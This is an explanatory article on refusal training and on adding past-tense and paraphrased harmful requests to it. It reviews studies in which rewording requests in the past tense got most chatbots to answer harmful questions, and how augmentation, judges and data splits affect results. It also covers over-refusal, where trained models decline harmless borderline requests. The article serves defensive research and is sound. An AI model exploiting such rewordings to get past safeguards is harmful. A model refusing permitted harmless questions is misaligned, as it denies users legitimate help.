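# Adding Paraphrased and Past-Tense Requests to Refusal Training, and How Far the Effect Generalizes

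## How models are trained to refuse, and why rewording matters

Refusal training teaches a chatbot to decline harmful requests. Developers show a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, harmful requests paired with refusals, and adjust the model until it refuses such requests itself. This works well when users state a request plainly, but less well when they reword it. In 2024, researchers found that putting a request in the past tense was often enough to get around the refusal. An obvious remedy is to reword the harmful training requests in the same way and train the model to refuse those too. Adding altered copies of training examples is called augmentation, and tense augmentation adds copies with the tense changed. Whether it protects a model against rewordings that were not in the training data, and how many harmless requests the model then refuses, depends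 a good deal on how the model learns to refuse.

### What one training example looks like

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Refusal training happens during fine-tuning.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the reply the developers want. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which analyzes why safety training fails, uses a mildly harmful prompt that asks which tools would cut down a stop sign. Pairing that prompt with a reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" makes a refusal example. During training, the model assigns some probability p to the desired reply, and an optimizer changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the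 loss, −ln p. If p is 0.02, the loss is 3.9. Once p has risen to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and further training on that example changes the weights very little.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, works on pairs of replies. One example holds the stop-sign question, a preferred reply (the refusal) and a rejected reply (an answer that lists the tools). The procedure keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference. For any reply y, let Δ(y) be the log-probability that the model in training gives to y, minus the log-probability that the frozen copy gives to it. The loss for the example is

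−ln σ( β · [Δ(refusal) − Δ(harmful answer)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that governs how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model shifts probability toward the refusal and away from the harmful answer, relative to where it started. For a harmless question developers can reverse the pair, so that the helpful answer wins and the refusal loses. Many companies also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned score of human approval steers the replies.

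A model that declines every request would perfectly fit a dataset made up only of refusals, so developers also include ordinary conversations with helpful answers.

### How researchers measure refusal

Most of the evidence on rewording is reported as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer from the model within a stated number of attempts. A judge, which is either a model or a fixed rule, decides whether each answer is harmful. The counterpart measure, over-refusal, is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses.

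Suppose a tester puts each of 50 harmful requests to a model once, and the judge flags two answers as harmful. The attack success rate is 4%. The tester then rewords each request 20 times and counts a request as a success if any of the 20 answers is harmful. If the judge finds at least one harmful answer for 30 of the requests, the rate is 60%, even though the model may have refused most of the 1,000 prompts. Finally, the tester sends 50 harmless requests and the model declines three, so the over-refusal rate is 6%.

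Success rates measured with different numbers of attempts are not comparable. A rewording with a 5% chance of success on each independent try has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in twenty tries.

The choice of judge also affects the measured success rate. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), the study behind tense augmentation, used three judges. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10. Llama-3 70B was instructed to call an answer unsafe only if it contained harmful content with specific details. The third judge was a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, so it mistakes a refusal in unusual words for compliance. Direct requests to GPT-4o mini succeeded 1% of the time according to GPT-4 and 34% according to the rule.

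Later work has made judges more careful. *StrongREJECT* is a common jailbreak test, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces its judge instructions. The judge decides whether the model refused, then scores how convincing and how specific the answer was, each from 1 to 5, choosing the higher score when in doubt. But *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. A false positive counts a failed attempt as a successful one, which raises the measured success rate.

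Evaluations need to measure over-refusal as well as attack success because a system that does nothing is trivially safe, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) point out in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They also worry that developers may train a system to recognize the form of a known attack and reject every prompt that has it, including benign ones. With past-tense augmentation, such a system would refuse history questions. To detect this, the harmless test requests need to be close to harmful ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 100 borderline requests that matched their harmful requests in topic.

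### No dataset holds every phrasing

If each word in a ten-word request can be any of three interchangeable words, the request can be written in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways without changing the word order, tense or language. Refusal data covers a handful of phrasings for each kind of harm, and the model has to generalize to the rest.

Refusal training often generalizes to requests unlike its examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite work by other groups in which preference training carried over from English to other languages, without needing refusal examples in each one. A request that resembles the training examples is in-distribution, and one that does not is out-of-distribution. These terms are relative to a particular dataset, so a sentence can be common in the pretraining data but out-of-distribution for refusal training.

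Wei and colleagues made that mismatch central to their explanation of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Pretraining uses more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so the model acquires abilities that no safety example covers. When a prompt uses one of those abilities, the model understands and follows the instruction instead of refusing. They called this failure mismatched generalization. Their main example was Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Large models had learned to read it in pretraining, but safety training had probably included nothing like it. They distinguished this failure from competing objectives, in which a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts they evaluated against the leading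 models of 2023.

They also doubted that making models larger would help. Larger models learn more abilities in pretraining, and unless safety training expands to match, it may leave more of those abilities uncovered.

But Base64 is very different from ordinary English, so one could accept everything in *Jailbroken* and still expect models to refuse harmful requests written in plain sentences, however they are worded.

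### The past-tense gap of 2024

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that expectation with about the smallest change available. They took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each one into a question about the past, up to 20 times. Both models ran at a sampling temperature of 1, a setting that makes output vary from one try to the next. One harmful answer in 20 counted as a success. They then repeated the procedure with the future tense. With GPT-4 as judge, the attack success rates were:

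| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 attempts | Future tense, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

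Developers trained R2D2, a research model, specifically to withstand one automated attack, but that training did not help it here. Llama-3 8B, the most resistant of the ten models, ran with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) that encourages refusal. The others ran with their default settings.

The extra attempts do not explain the gap between 20 past-tense attempts and one direct request. A single past-tense attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) put each original request from the same benchmark to GPT-4o 100 times and got a harmful answer at least once for only 3% of them. The past-tense success rate also levels off after about ten attempts. If every request had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all of them would have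 succeeded within 20, so the 12% that never succeeded must differ from the rest. Topic accounts for part of the difference, since success was near total for most models on hacking, fraud and economic harm, and lower on harassment, disinformation and sexual content.

The gap appears with either judge, but its size varies. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 65% when judged by Llama-3 70B, and from 13% to 73% under the phrase-matching rule. The Llama-3 figure is probably the more cautious estimate, since that judge required specific details. It is harder to tell whether a past-tense version still asks for the same thing. A question about what people once did can be a real history question, and a general answer to it may be of little use to someone who wanted instructions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this in the o1 models, where many answers counted as successes were less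 useful to an attacker than the score suggested.

Adding past-tense requests paired with refusals to GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning data closed the gap in how it refused harmful requests reworded in the past tense, so training on such examples became a possible fix.

### Ordinary paraphrases

Models were unusually vulnerable to past-tense requests, but other rewordings also drew harmful answers. Addepalli and colleagues wrote 1,000 variants of each benchmark request with no instruction to evade anything. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers when each original request was tried once. With plain paraphrases, it answered at least one of the 1,000 harmfully for 67% of the requests. With questions that were only related in content, the figure was 89%.

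One success in 1,000 tries is a lenient standard. Requiring ten successes lowers the rates for GPT-4o to 38% and 68%. On average, about 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases of each request worked, or roughly 2%, compared with 57% for a single past-tense attempt in the earlier study. The two studies used different judges and temperature settings, so the comparison is rough, but a more than twentyfold difference is too large for that to explain. This was good reason to train against the past tense in particular, but the many other paraphrases that sometimes work are equally good reason to doubt that training on one kind of rewording would be enough.

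They also measured how close each variant was to its original, using an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie near each other. Variants closer to the original request succeeded less often. This is what we would expect if refusals are firmest around the training examples and weaken with distance. Addepalli and colleagues suspected that the newer models' training data included the benchmark requests. If so, a 0% success rate on direct requests is weak evidence of how the models handle harmful requests in general.

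### What later tests show

The 2024 figures are out of date, since the models in the table now have successors. The best later evidence on tense comes from August 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published its results from a joint exercise in which it and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI asked the models 60 prohibited questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were generally robust but most vulnerable to the past tense. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 resisted it better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more consistently vulnerable to it. OpenAI did not report success rates by tense. When its staff read the answers, they also found that the automatic judge often marked tactful redirections as failures, and did so more often for the two Claude models.

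*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025), a study of a defense, ran the 20-attempt test on four smaller open models and measured past-tense success rates between 28% and 51% before applying any defense, but all four models date from 2024. On image generators, *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that past-tense wording still got past safeguards, and did so more often than future-tense wording.

For the leading text models of 2026, there seems to be no published past-tense rate. The tests that do exist pool many attacks or sort them in other ways:

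- Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, found that GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 92% of the time on standard benchmarks and 54% of the time under 30 known attacks. Only 6% of the harmful requests failed under every one of the 30.
- Maple and colleagues measured a rise in unsafe answers from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on altered ones, across eight open-weight systems. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark, withholds the list of attacks so that developers cannot tune their systems to it.
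- *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts a success only when four of five judges agree. A single persuasive rewording succeeded 3.00% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against the later Fable 5.1.

The jailbreak section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no figure for tense either, but it does test transfer, meaning protection against attacks that weren't in the training data. Half of the adversarial prompts in its fixed test came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI reports high refusal rates on this test and an improvement over its earlier models.

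The standard for good behavior has also changed. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI replaced refusal-based training with what it calls safe completion, according to SC World's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*. The main safety measure in the Astra card is therefore whether the response breaks OpenAI's policies, and a model can pass without refusing. A careful, general answer to a past-tense question may count as a success under that standard, while a judge that checks only for refusals would have recorded a jailbreak.

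## How reworded training examples are made

Developers make reworded refusal examples by rewriting harmful requests they already have, discarding the rewrites that went wrong, pairing the rest with refusals, and mixing the result with harmless conversations. A mistake at any step can teach the model to refuse the wrong things or can inflate test results.

### Building the dataset

Researchers call the original requests seeds and usually take them from public collections. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, started with 1,627 harmful prompts, of which 1,483 came from BeaverTails, 80 from HarmBench and 64 from AdvBench. They sampled across categories of harm, which matters because a category with no seeds gets no reworded copies.

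A language model then rewrites each seed several times. Most language models have had refusal training, so the rewriter may refuse or return a milder request. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by making most of their rewordings with translation software and a rule-based program, neither of which refuses. At Apple, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, had models without safety restrictions write the unsafe examples.

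The next step is filtering, which should remove near-duplicates of the seed, copies whose meaning has changed, and any text in which the rewriter refused. Zhou and colleagues scored the character overlap between each paraphrase and its seed from 0 to 1, and accepted paraphrases between 0.30 and 0.88. Overlap is a crude test of meaning, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing the score. Brugere and colleagues instead filtered with two models. One judged whether the copy was equivalent to the seed, and the other, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, had to classify the copy as unsafe.

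Filtering can also leave the most dangerous topics with the fewest reworded copies, because the rewriter may refuse those requests most often. Counting the remaining copies by topic would show these gaps.

Developers then pair each surviving copy with a refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attached the same one-line apology to every past-tense copy, while Brugere and colleagues used the model's own refusals to the harmful prompts. For the harmless part of the mix, Brugere and colleagues took 52,002 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They also tried harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

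### Keeping twins out of the test set

The last step is to split the data into training and test sets by seed, so that all the copies of one request end up in the same set. If each seed has eight reworded copies and a developer instead assigns each copy to training or test by a coin flip, a given test copy has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.5⁷) of having at least one other copy of the same request in training. The model could then refuse the test copy because it resembles a training sentence, and the test would overstate how well refusal carries over to new requests.

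Andriushchenko and Flammarion made 394 past-tense training examples from 50 of their benchmark requests and tested on the other 50. Brugere and colleagues separated training and test data further by testing on a different collection, CatQA, and automatically checking that it shared no prompt with the training pools.

A check for prompts shared between training and test sets can miss a request that has been reworded. Public collections also overlap, as JailbreakBench includes some AdvBench requests, so a model trained on reworded AdvBench requests could be tested on the originals. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates when they combined HarmBench and AdvBench, and a developer needs to do the same across training and test collections. Even when the two sets share no seed requests, the test only covers new requests reworded in a familiar way.

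### The training objective

The objective has one part for harmful requests and one for harmless ones:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/|T|) Σ_{t in T} ℓ(t(xᵢ), rᵢ) + λ · (1/M) Σⱼ ℓ(zⱼ, aⱼ)

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- xᵢ is one of N harmful seed requests, and rᵢ is the refusal paired with it.
- T is the set of rewordings, |T| is how many there are, and t(xᵢ) is the request after rewording t. T normally includes the option of leaving the request unchanged, so that the model keeps refusing the plain version.
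- ℓ is the loss on one example, −ln p, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
- zⱼ is one of M harmless prompts, and aⱼ is a helpful answer to it.
- λ is the mixing weight, which sets how much the harmless part counts.

Suppose T contains the plain request, a past-tense version and a paraphrase, and the model refuses them with probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.6. The three losses are about 0.11, 3.00 and 0.51, and their average is 1.20. The past-tense version contributes most of the loss, so training mainly changes how the model responds to it. Once its refusal probability also reaches 0.9, the average falls to 0.24.

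Filtering usually leaves some seed requests with more copies than others. Dividing by |T|, the number of copies left for a request, gives every request the same total weight. Otherwise, requests that are easy to reword would dominate training.

If λ is zero, a model can reach a very low loss by refusing everything. As λ rises, refusing a harmless prompt adds more to the loss, and refusing the last few harmful ones reduces it by relatively less. Many developers set no explicit λ and just shuffle the two kinds of example together. If every example counts equally and a share s of them are refusals, this is equivalent to setting λ to (1 − s)/s, so a mix with 2% refusals has a λ of 49 and one with 30% has a λ of about 2.3. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared several mixes between these two. Some training software averages over tokens instead of examples, which gives harmless data even more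 weight because a one-line refusal is much shorter than a normal answer.

Brugere and colleagues used a training objective with separate weights for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. When they set the second weight to zero, the over-refusal rate of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 7% to 29%, and the share of coherent replies fell from 100% to 59%. The results varied widely between training runs. Their objective also pushes the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts more alike, so plain augmentation without harmless examples would probably do less damage.

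### Kinds of rewording

Changing a request's tense is the smallest of the common rewordings. It keeps most of the words, and a language model can do it in one step. But it often turns the request from an instruction into a question about what other people did.

A paraphrase changes the wording of a request but usually keeps the instruction. Paraphrases vary more than tense changes, and their quality depends on the rewriter.

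In round-trip translation, software translates the request into another language and back into English. Zhou and colleagues tried languages far from English, such as Japanese, Finnish and Arabic, in a fixed order and kept the first result in their overlap range. Ordinary translation software doesn't refuse to translate requests, but any translation errors end up in the copies.

Fixed templates place the request inside standard text, such as a fictional scene. The request's wording stays the same, so its meaning is less likely to change, and one template works for any number of requests. But every request that uses the template has the same text around it. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to invent varied scenarios rather than use a fixed list.

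For comparison, Liu and colleagues also made 3,000 training examples by plain rewriting. Training on these cut the success rate of a template-based attack on the Qwen2.5 model only from 100% to 94%, which suggests that simple paraphrases add little protection against requests wrapped in a template.

### What a larger pool added in INSEP

Brugere and colleagues generated three paraphrases of each of their 1,627 prompts and also translated the prompts through Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. After filtering, the harmful pool had these sizes:

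| Harmful pool | Prompts | Gain over the seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 1,627 | – |
| With paraphrases | 3,263 | 1,636 |
| With round-trip translations | 2,831 | 1,204 |
| With both | 5,056 | 3,429 |

Three paraphrases per prompt make 4,881 candidates, so about a third were kept. If every prompt also went through all three languages, about a quarter of the translations were kept. The two separate gains add up to 2,840, which is 589 less than the combined gain. Brugere and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they may have paraphrased some of the translated prompts too.

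Tripling the pool made almost no difference. Brugere and colleagues compared the pools on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, using a composite score of safety under attack, willingness to answer harmless prompts, and accuracy on a general knowledge test. The larger pool scored 0.700 against 0.698 for the seeds alone with one method of choosing training batches, and 0.689 against 0.694 with the other. They also write that a later search over training settings favored the larger pool, but the search results they cite do not include the choice of pool.

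A pool of 50,050 harmful prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, did slightly worse, scoring 0.668 and 0.665 when paired with the same Alpaca data. The model trained on it was about as safe under attack but refused 21% to 23% of borderline harmless prompts, compared with 10% to 12% for the smaller pools.

However, these results provide little evidence about protection against rewording. INSEP is a defense against abliteration, in which someone with a copy of an open model edits its weights to remove refusal. Most attacks in the comparison were edits of that kind, and none reworded the harmful request. A pool of paraphrases might help more against paraphrased requests, but the study did not test this.

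### Paraphrasing on a larger scale

Developers also use reworded requests to train guardrails, which are separate models that label a user's message as safe or unsafe. Each training example pairs a message with a label instead of a refusal. Ilin and colleagues generated 1 million synthetic queries for a small guardrail. Of these, 200,000 were paraphrases of existing queries, including some that changed the tense, and models wrote the other 800,000 as new queries.

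Half of the paraphrases were of safe queries and half of unsafe ones. This balance is useful because a guardrail trained on past-tense wording only in unsafe examples could learn to flag the tense itself. The refusal-training recipe lacks this balance if developers reword only the harmful requests.

Ilin and colleagues then measured how the guardrail improved as they added synthetic data. The table shows its F1 scores on four public tests. F1 combines the share of unsafe messages the guardrail catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

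| Synthetic queries added | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.632 | 0.492 | 0.846 | 0.829 |
| 100,000 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| 200,000 | 0.650 | 0.581 | 0.859 | 0.813 |
| 500,000 | 0.661 | 0.560 | 0.867 | 0.796 |
| 1 million | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.881 | 0.855 |

Only the HarmBench score rose steadily, and HarmBench contains no safe messages, so a guardrail that flagged every message would score perfectly. On ToxicChat, which consists of real user messages, the first 100,000 queries helped most, and the score fell slightly with each further increase. The scores also do not show how much of the effect came from paraphrases and how much from newly written queries.

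Filtering the synthetic queries helped more than adding to them. Ilin and colleagues kept only those whose embeddings were close to those of real ToxicChat messages, and the F1 score on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77 with a smaller training set. Part of that gain may come from choosing data that resembles the test, but the result still suggests that a developer should check the reworded copies before generating more.

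### When the copied refusal is the wrong answer

Augmentation assumes that a reworded request deserves the same reply as the original. The assumption is weakest for the past tense.

Given the mild request "What tools would cut down a stop sign?" from *Jailbroken*, a rewriter might return "What tools did people use to cut down stop signs?" An answer would list the same tools, so if the developer wants the original refused, the copy should be paired with a refusal too. But the rewriter might also return "Why did people steal stop signs in the 1980s?", a history question that a student or local reporter could well ask. Pairing that version with a refusal trains the model to refuse a harmless question.

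Both copies would pass the overlap test. The first scores about 0.76 against the original and the second about 0.43, both within the range Zhou and colleagues accepted. A better test is whether a good answer to the copy would give the user what the original request asked for. Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined a successful jailbreak similarly, using a judge that compared the model's answer to the original request and ignored the rewording.

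Requests to write something are especially likely to change meaning when reworded. In one example that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave their rewriter, a request for a social media post encouraging harmful behavior became a question about how people had encouraged it, which can be answered fully without writing a post. They found that the past tense worked less well as an attack for very specific requests, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, and this change of task may be part of the reason. Some reworded training examples therefore need different answers from their seed requests.

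Using a safety classifier to check that every copy is still harmful, as Brugere and colleagues did, would remove most of the history questions, but it may also remove the copies most useful for training. OpenAI's o1 models had a filter that blocked potentially harmful requests before the model answered. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it blocked 78% of their present-tense requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones. A classifier with the same weakness would discard many past-tense copies that are still harmful and keep those that are easiest to recognize.

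Developers can also leave out doubtful copies or have people review them. Another option is to write a new reply that answers the historical question without giving the method. This takes more work than copying a refusal, but it suits a model trained to give safe, partial answers.

### How often rewordings keep their meaning

Zhou and colleagues made four reworded versions of each of 370 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each version kept the original intent. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 automatically generated paraphrases of sentences from a test of social bias.

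| Rewording | Study | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English with Chinese phrases mixed in | Zhou and colleagues | 94.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | Zhou and colleagues | 93.8% |
| Round-trip translation | Zhou and colleagues | 91.9% |
| Indirect or hypothetical question | Zhou and colleagues | 82.4% |
| Active to passive voice, or the reverse | Chataigner and colleagues | 33% (ChatGPT), 39% (DeepSeek) |

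The rewriter sometimes softened a request into an abstract question when making the indirect version, as a change of tense can. About 65 of the 370 indirect versions had lost the original intent, and a developer who attached a refusal to every version would include them. The figure is approximate because one model made all the judgments and Zhou and colleagues had no human labels to check them against.

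The low figures for grammatical voice come from a stricter test. To pass, a paraphrase had to keep the meaning, sound natural, and make only the change that the instructions called for. Most of the failures were failures to follow the instructions, so the real rate of changed meaning must be lower than 61% to 67%. Still, the result shows that models can be unreliable at a purely grammatical rewrite. Automatic filters did not solve the problem, as people rejected more than half of the voice changes that the filters had accepted. The annotators also often disagreed with each other about these sentences.

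Filters do better on questions with a definite answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of model reliability, kept a paraphrase only when every automatic judge rated it equivalent. On about 1,250 pairs of mathematical and factual questions, the filter's decisions matched human judgments 92% to 98% of the time. Results for longer texts seem similar. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged 92% to 98% of paraphrased reasoning traces (a model's full written-out reasoning on a problem) equivalent to the originals, though the paraphrases sometimes lost subtle points in mathematics and logic.

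None of these studies measured how often a harmful request keeps its meaning when a model puts it in the past tense. The closest comparison is probably rewriting requests as indirect questions, because both changes can turn a request for help into a general question. If the rates are similar, nearly one past-tense copy in five would lose its original meaning, but developers would need to check a sample by hand to know the rate for their own data.

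## The experiment that added past-tense refusals

Only one published experiment has tried tense augmentation on a commercial model. After measuring the past-tense gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests paired with refusals, then repeated the attack. The attack almost stopped working on requests outside the training data, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Both effects depended on how much ordinary conversation the training data included.

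### Four copies of one model

The experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers upload examples and trains a private copy of a model on them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion randomly chose 50 JailbreakBench requests to supply the 394 past-tense training examples, about eight per request, and kept another 50 for testing. Every past-tense example had the reply "Sorry, I can't help with that". The rest of the training data was ordinary conversation from OpenHermes-2.5, a public chat dataset.

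They trained four copies, with refusals making up 2%, 5%, 10% and 30% of the training data. They then attacked each copy as before, with up to 20 past-tense versions of every test request. To measure over-refusal, they used Llama-3 8B to classify which replies to the 100 borderline harmless requests were refusals.

In each of the last three columns below, the first figure is the success rate for direct requests and the second is the rate for past-tense versions.

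| Refusals in the training data | Over-refusal | GPT-4 judge | Llama-3 70B judge | Phrase-matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 3% | 0% → 74% | 0% → 47% | 5% → 73% |
| 2% | 6% | 2% → 24% | 0% → 10% | 12% → 38% |
| 5% | 22% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6% → 2% |
| 10% | 32% | 0% → 2% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
| 30% | 61% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

When refusals made up 5% of the training data, neither model judge found any harmful answers. Raising the share further brought no measurable gain in safety, while over-refusal rose from 22% to 61%. The 2% mix cut the success rate of past-tense attacks by about two thirds and added only three refusals per 100 harmless requests. The best mix for this model may well lie between 2% and 5%, a range the experiment didn't cover.

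A 5% share is also a common figure for ordinary refusal training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of over-refusal, cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which training data with about 5% refusal examples was often enough for a model to reply safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed a similar share just to learn to refuse past-tense requests, although it already refused direct ones. The models and datasets differ, so the match may be a coincidence.

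For the copy trained on 5% refusals, the phrase-matching rule counted three of 50 direct requests as successful but only one past-tense request, even though each past-tense request had 20 chances to succeed. GPT-4 counted none of either kind as successful. The copy had learned to answer past-tense requests with one stock apology, which the rule recognizes, but it probably still refused some direct requests in wording the rule missed.

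The harmless requests in the over-refusal test were mostly present-tense instructions, so the results show that adding refusals only for past-tense questions also made the model more likely to refuse present-tense requests. The model therefore learned something broader than "refuse harmful questions about the past".

### Share and size changed together

Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the 394 refusals fixed and varied the amount of ordinary conversation. Dividing 394 by each share gives the size of the datasets:

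| Share of refusals | Refusals | Ordinary conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 394 | about 19,306 | about 19,700 |
| 5% | 394 | about 7,486 | about 7,880 |
| 10% | 394 | about 3,546 | about 3,940 |
| 30% | 394 | about 919 | about 1,313 |

The 2% dataset is 15 times the size of the 30% one. If every copy made the same number of passes through its data, which the paper does not report, the 2% copy also had 15 times as much training. Its weaker protection could come from the low share of refusals, or from thousands of extra updates that made the model more likely to answer. Two results weakly suggest the second explanation. The 2% copy was the only one to give a harmful answer to a direct request according to GPT-4, and the phrase-matching rule flagged 12% of its replies to direct requests (six of 50), against 5% for the untuned model. But one harmful answer and six flagged replies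 could easily be chance.

The experiment doesn't show whether the share of past-tense refusals or their number matters, which affects how many a developer would need. If the share matters, a developer with a million fine-tuning examples would need about 50,000 past-tense refusals to reach 5%. If the number matters, 394 might be enough, or 0.04% of the data. To find out, a developer would have to vary the two independently, for example by training on 394 and 3,940 refusals at each of several dataset sizes.

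### How much the zeros prove

With 50 test requests, each request accounts for two percentage points. The 2% success rate for the copy trained on 10% refusals comes from a single request, so we can't tell from the results of 0%, 2% and 0% which of the three larger shares protects best.

A score of zero on 50 requests is also consistent with a true success rate above zero. If the attack works on a share p of such requests, the chance of seeing no success among 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so the upper limit on the true rate at 95% confidence is nearly 6%. Lowering that limit below 1% would take about 300 test requests with no successes, three times the number in the whole benchmark. The three mixes can't be combined into 150 requests because all of them were tested on the same 50.

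The limit applies to 20 attempts per request, and a determined attacker can make more. On GPT-4o, Andriushchenko and Flammarion reached a 100% success rate by allowing 100 attempts on a different set of 50 requests. If a fine-tuned copy gave a harmful answer to one past-tense prompt in every thousand, it would have a 37% chance of a perfect score on the test, which used at most 1,000 prompts per copy. With 100 attempts per request, the attack would still succeed against that copy on nearly 10% of requests.

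The result for the 2% mix is less certain. Its 24% success rate comes from 12 of 50 requests, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 37%.

### Where the untuned row comes from

The baseline success rates for the untuned model cover all 100 requests, including the 50 that supplied the training data, while the rates for the fine-tuned copies cover only the other 50. A test on 50 requests can only produce even percentages, and all 24 rates for the fine-tuned copies are even. The untuned row includes 47%, 73% and 5%, and its figures are identical to those for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the main experiment, which used all 100 requests.

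This makes little difference to the main result. The attack succeeded on 74 of the 100 requests, so at least 24 of those successes must be in the test half, and the untuned rate there must be at least 48%. With a random split it would probably be between 66% and 82%. A fall to 24%, and then to about zero, is far too large for the choice of requests to explain. The mismatch matters more when a comparison depends on a difference of a few percentage points, as the next one does.

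### The comparison with Llama-3 8B

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared their 2% copy with Llama-3 8B. Past-tense attacks succeeded 27% of the time on Llama-3 8B and 24% of the time on the copy. Llama-3 8B refused 19% of the borderline harmless requests, and the copy refused 6%. They concluded that the copy improved the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures.

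The over-refusal half of this claim is fairly solid, since 6 refusals against 19 on 100 requests is unlikely to be chance. The half about attacks depends on the judge. Past-tense requests succeeded 10% of the time against the copy and 9% against Llama-3 8B when Llama-3 70B was the judge, and 38% and 32% under the phrase-matching rule. With either judge, the copy is slightly worse on attacks, so it no longer beats Llama-3 8B on both measures. All three differences in attack success are within sampling error, and the Llama-3 8B figures again come from all 100 requests. A safer conclusion is that the copy resisted the attack about as well as Llama-3 8B and refused fewer harmless requests.

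They also expected that more data would improve the trade-off further, but did not test this.

### What the experiment left untested

The test requests were new to the model, but they were reworded in a familiar way. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the past-tense test versions from the same instructions and examples used in the main attack, and presumably wrote the training versions the same way, so both sets probably share similar openings and sentence structures. The test included no past-tense questions written by hand, which might be phrased quite differently. A random split of 100 requests in ten categories also almost certainly puts every category in both halves, so the results do not show whether the copies would refuse past-tense requests about a kind of harm that was missing from training.

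Andriushchenko and Flammarion reported no results for any fine-tuned copy on future-tense requests, paraphrases, translations or any other rewording besides the past tense, so their evidence covers only protection against the rewording they trained on. The most obvious missing test is the future tense. They had already measured a 25% future-tense success rate for untuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, so if past-tense training had no effect on that rate, they would have expected 12 or 13 successes on the 50 test requests, which is enough to tell apart from zero even in a small test.

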